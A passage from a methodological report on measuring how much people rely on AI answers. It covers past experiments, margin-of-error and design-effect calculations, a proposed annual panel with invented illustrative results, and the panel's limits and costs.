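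Existing experiments offer solutions to several practical problems. Because chatbots vary their answers, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) showed participants who consulted the AI one of three responses that a model had given earlier to the same question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used two-choice questions that people found hard and felt unsure about. Easy questions would reveal little about reliance, because people could spot every error. The study's consent form warned of some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. It also forbade people to use Google, a rule that a survey measuring whether people check AI answers would have to drop.

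Experiments often include far more errors than people meet in daily life. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for instance, aimed to make half of its chatbot's first answers wrong. A large survey can use a more realistic error rate. If 1,070 people see ten answers each, and half of the people see one wrong answer, only 5% of all answers are wrong. That still gives 535 wrong answers, each seen by a different person.

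### How many people to ask

The number 1,070 comes from the standard formula for a percentage. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is at most

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of independent responses. The 0.25 is the worst case, when opinion divides evenly. For a margin of 3 points, *n* has to be 0.9604 ÷ 0.03² = 1,067. The 535 wrong answers would give a margin of about 4.2 points.

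Weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. The survey by Imagining the Digital Future had a design effect of 1.37, so its 500 respondents were equivalent to 365 unweighted ones (500 ÷ 1.37), and its margin of error was 5.1 points. With the same weighting, a pollster would need about 1,470 people for a margin of 3 points.

Repeated responses from one person also add less information than responses from different people, because someone who accepts one AI answer unchecked will probably accept the next. If each person gives *m* responses and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Biswas and Lin found a correlation of 0.207 between acts of scrutiny in the same conversation. The table uses that figure for illustration and ignores weighting.

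| People | Answers each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,070 | 1 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 3.0 points |
| 107 | 10 | 1,070 | 374 | 5.1 points |
| 306 | 10 | 3,060 | 1,069 | 3.0 points |
| 1,070 | 10 | 10,700 | 3,737 | 1.6 points |

Estimating reliance separately for each task requires many more people. If the 535 wrong answers are split equally among five tasks, each task has 107 and a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points, with errors still at 5%, would take about 10,700 people. Researchers could lower the cost by showing more errors to some respondents and comparing them with the rest to find out whether the higher rate makes people more suspicious.

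### A panel that follows the same people

To find out whether the public is getting better at relying on AI, a researcher would have to repeat these measurements with the same people, perhaps once a year. Each wave would record how much people said they trusted AI, how accurate they believed it to be on each task, how often they accepted right and wrong answers, and how often they checked each kind. The researcher would test the named systems on the same tasks at about the same time.

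Following the same people also makes changes easier to detect. If two separate samples each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. If the same people answer twice and their answers correlate at 0.6, that margin falls to 3 × √(2 × 0.4) = 2.7 points.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) is a two-wave survey that defined AI for respondents before asking how acceptable they would find AI decisions in areas such as loans and medical diagnosis. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied records of how its staff used Claude Code. Agents would be the hardest to include. Verí found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to supervise one, from limiting its permissions to recovering from its mistakes.

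The invented figures below show a first wave and four possible results a year later.

| | Stated trust | Tested accuracy | Believed accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 40% | 80% | 70% | 75% | 45% |
| Result A | 40% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 35% |
| Result B | 40% | 90% | 70% | 75% | 45% |
| Result C | 50% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 60% |
| Result D | 50% | 80% | 95% | 85% | 65% |

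Result A is the best. People's estimates are 2 points too low instead of 10, and the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accept has grown from 30 points to 50, so they have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In B, people behave as before, but their calibration is worse because the system improved and their estimates didn't. Stated trust is 40% in both results.

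C and D also differ greatly, although stated trust rises by the same amount in both. In C, calibration improves but discrimination doesn't, because people accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers. There are fewer wrong answers to accept, however, so errors get through in 6 of every 100 answers instead of 9. In D, people go from underestimating the system by 10 points to overestimating it by 15, and errors get through in 13 of every 100 answers.

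Figures on how often people check AI answers, and which answers they check, would also help. Fewer checks overall would be a good sign if people still checked the answers most likely to be wrong or to do harm, and a bad sign if they stopped checking those first.

### What a panel would still miss

Models change between survey waves, and so do their mistakes. If people accept more wrong answers in the second year, they may have become careless, or the newer model's errors may be more convincing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by including some first-wave answers in the second wave and showing them to people who hadn't seen them. Since those answers are the same in both waves, any change in how people treat them would have to come from a change in the people.

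Taking part also teaches people about AI. Researchers who show participants false answers ought to correct them afterwards. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, labels showing the chatbot's confidence or sources no longer affected people's opinions once they knew whether the answer was right. After several waves, panel members may know more about chatbots' errors than the public does. Surveying a fresh sample in each wave would show how much the panel differs from the public.

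The tasks remain artificial. People may check more when they know that researchers are watching, or less because a wrong answer costs them only a few cents. The survey's questions also aren't their own, and someone who would accept any answer about medieval history may be careful about her child's medicine. Members could volunteer their real chat records for comparison, but these can reveal illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and the people willing to share them may not be typical. Software on members' devices could send only counts, such as how often each member opened a source, but researchers then couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

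A panel would also be expensive. *Human Trust in AI Search* paid its participants $2.40 each, or about $11,800 in all, for one session of about 14 minutes. A panel would have to pay people in every wave, replace those who leave and hire experts to mark the AI's answers in subjects such as medicine. An ordinary trust question requires none of this, which is one reason trust polls far outnumber measurements of reliance.
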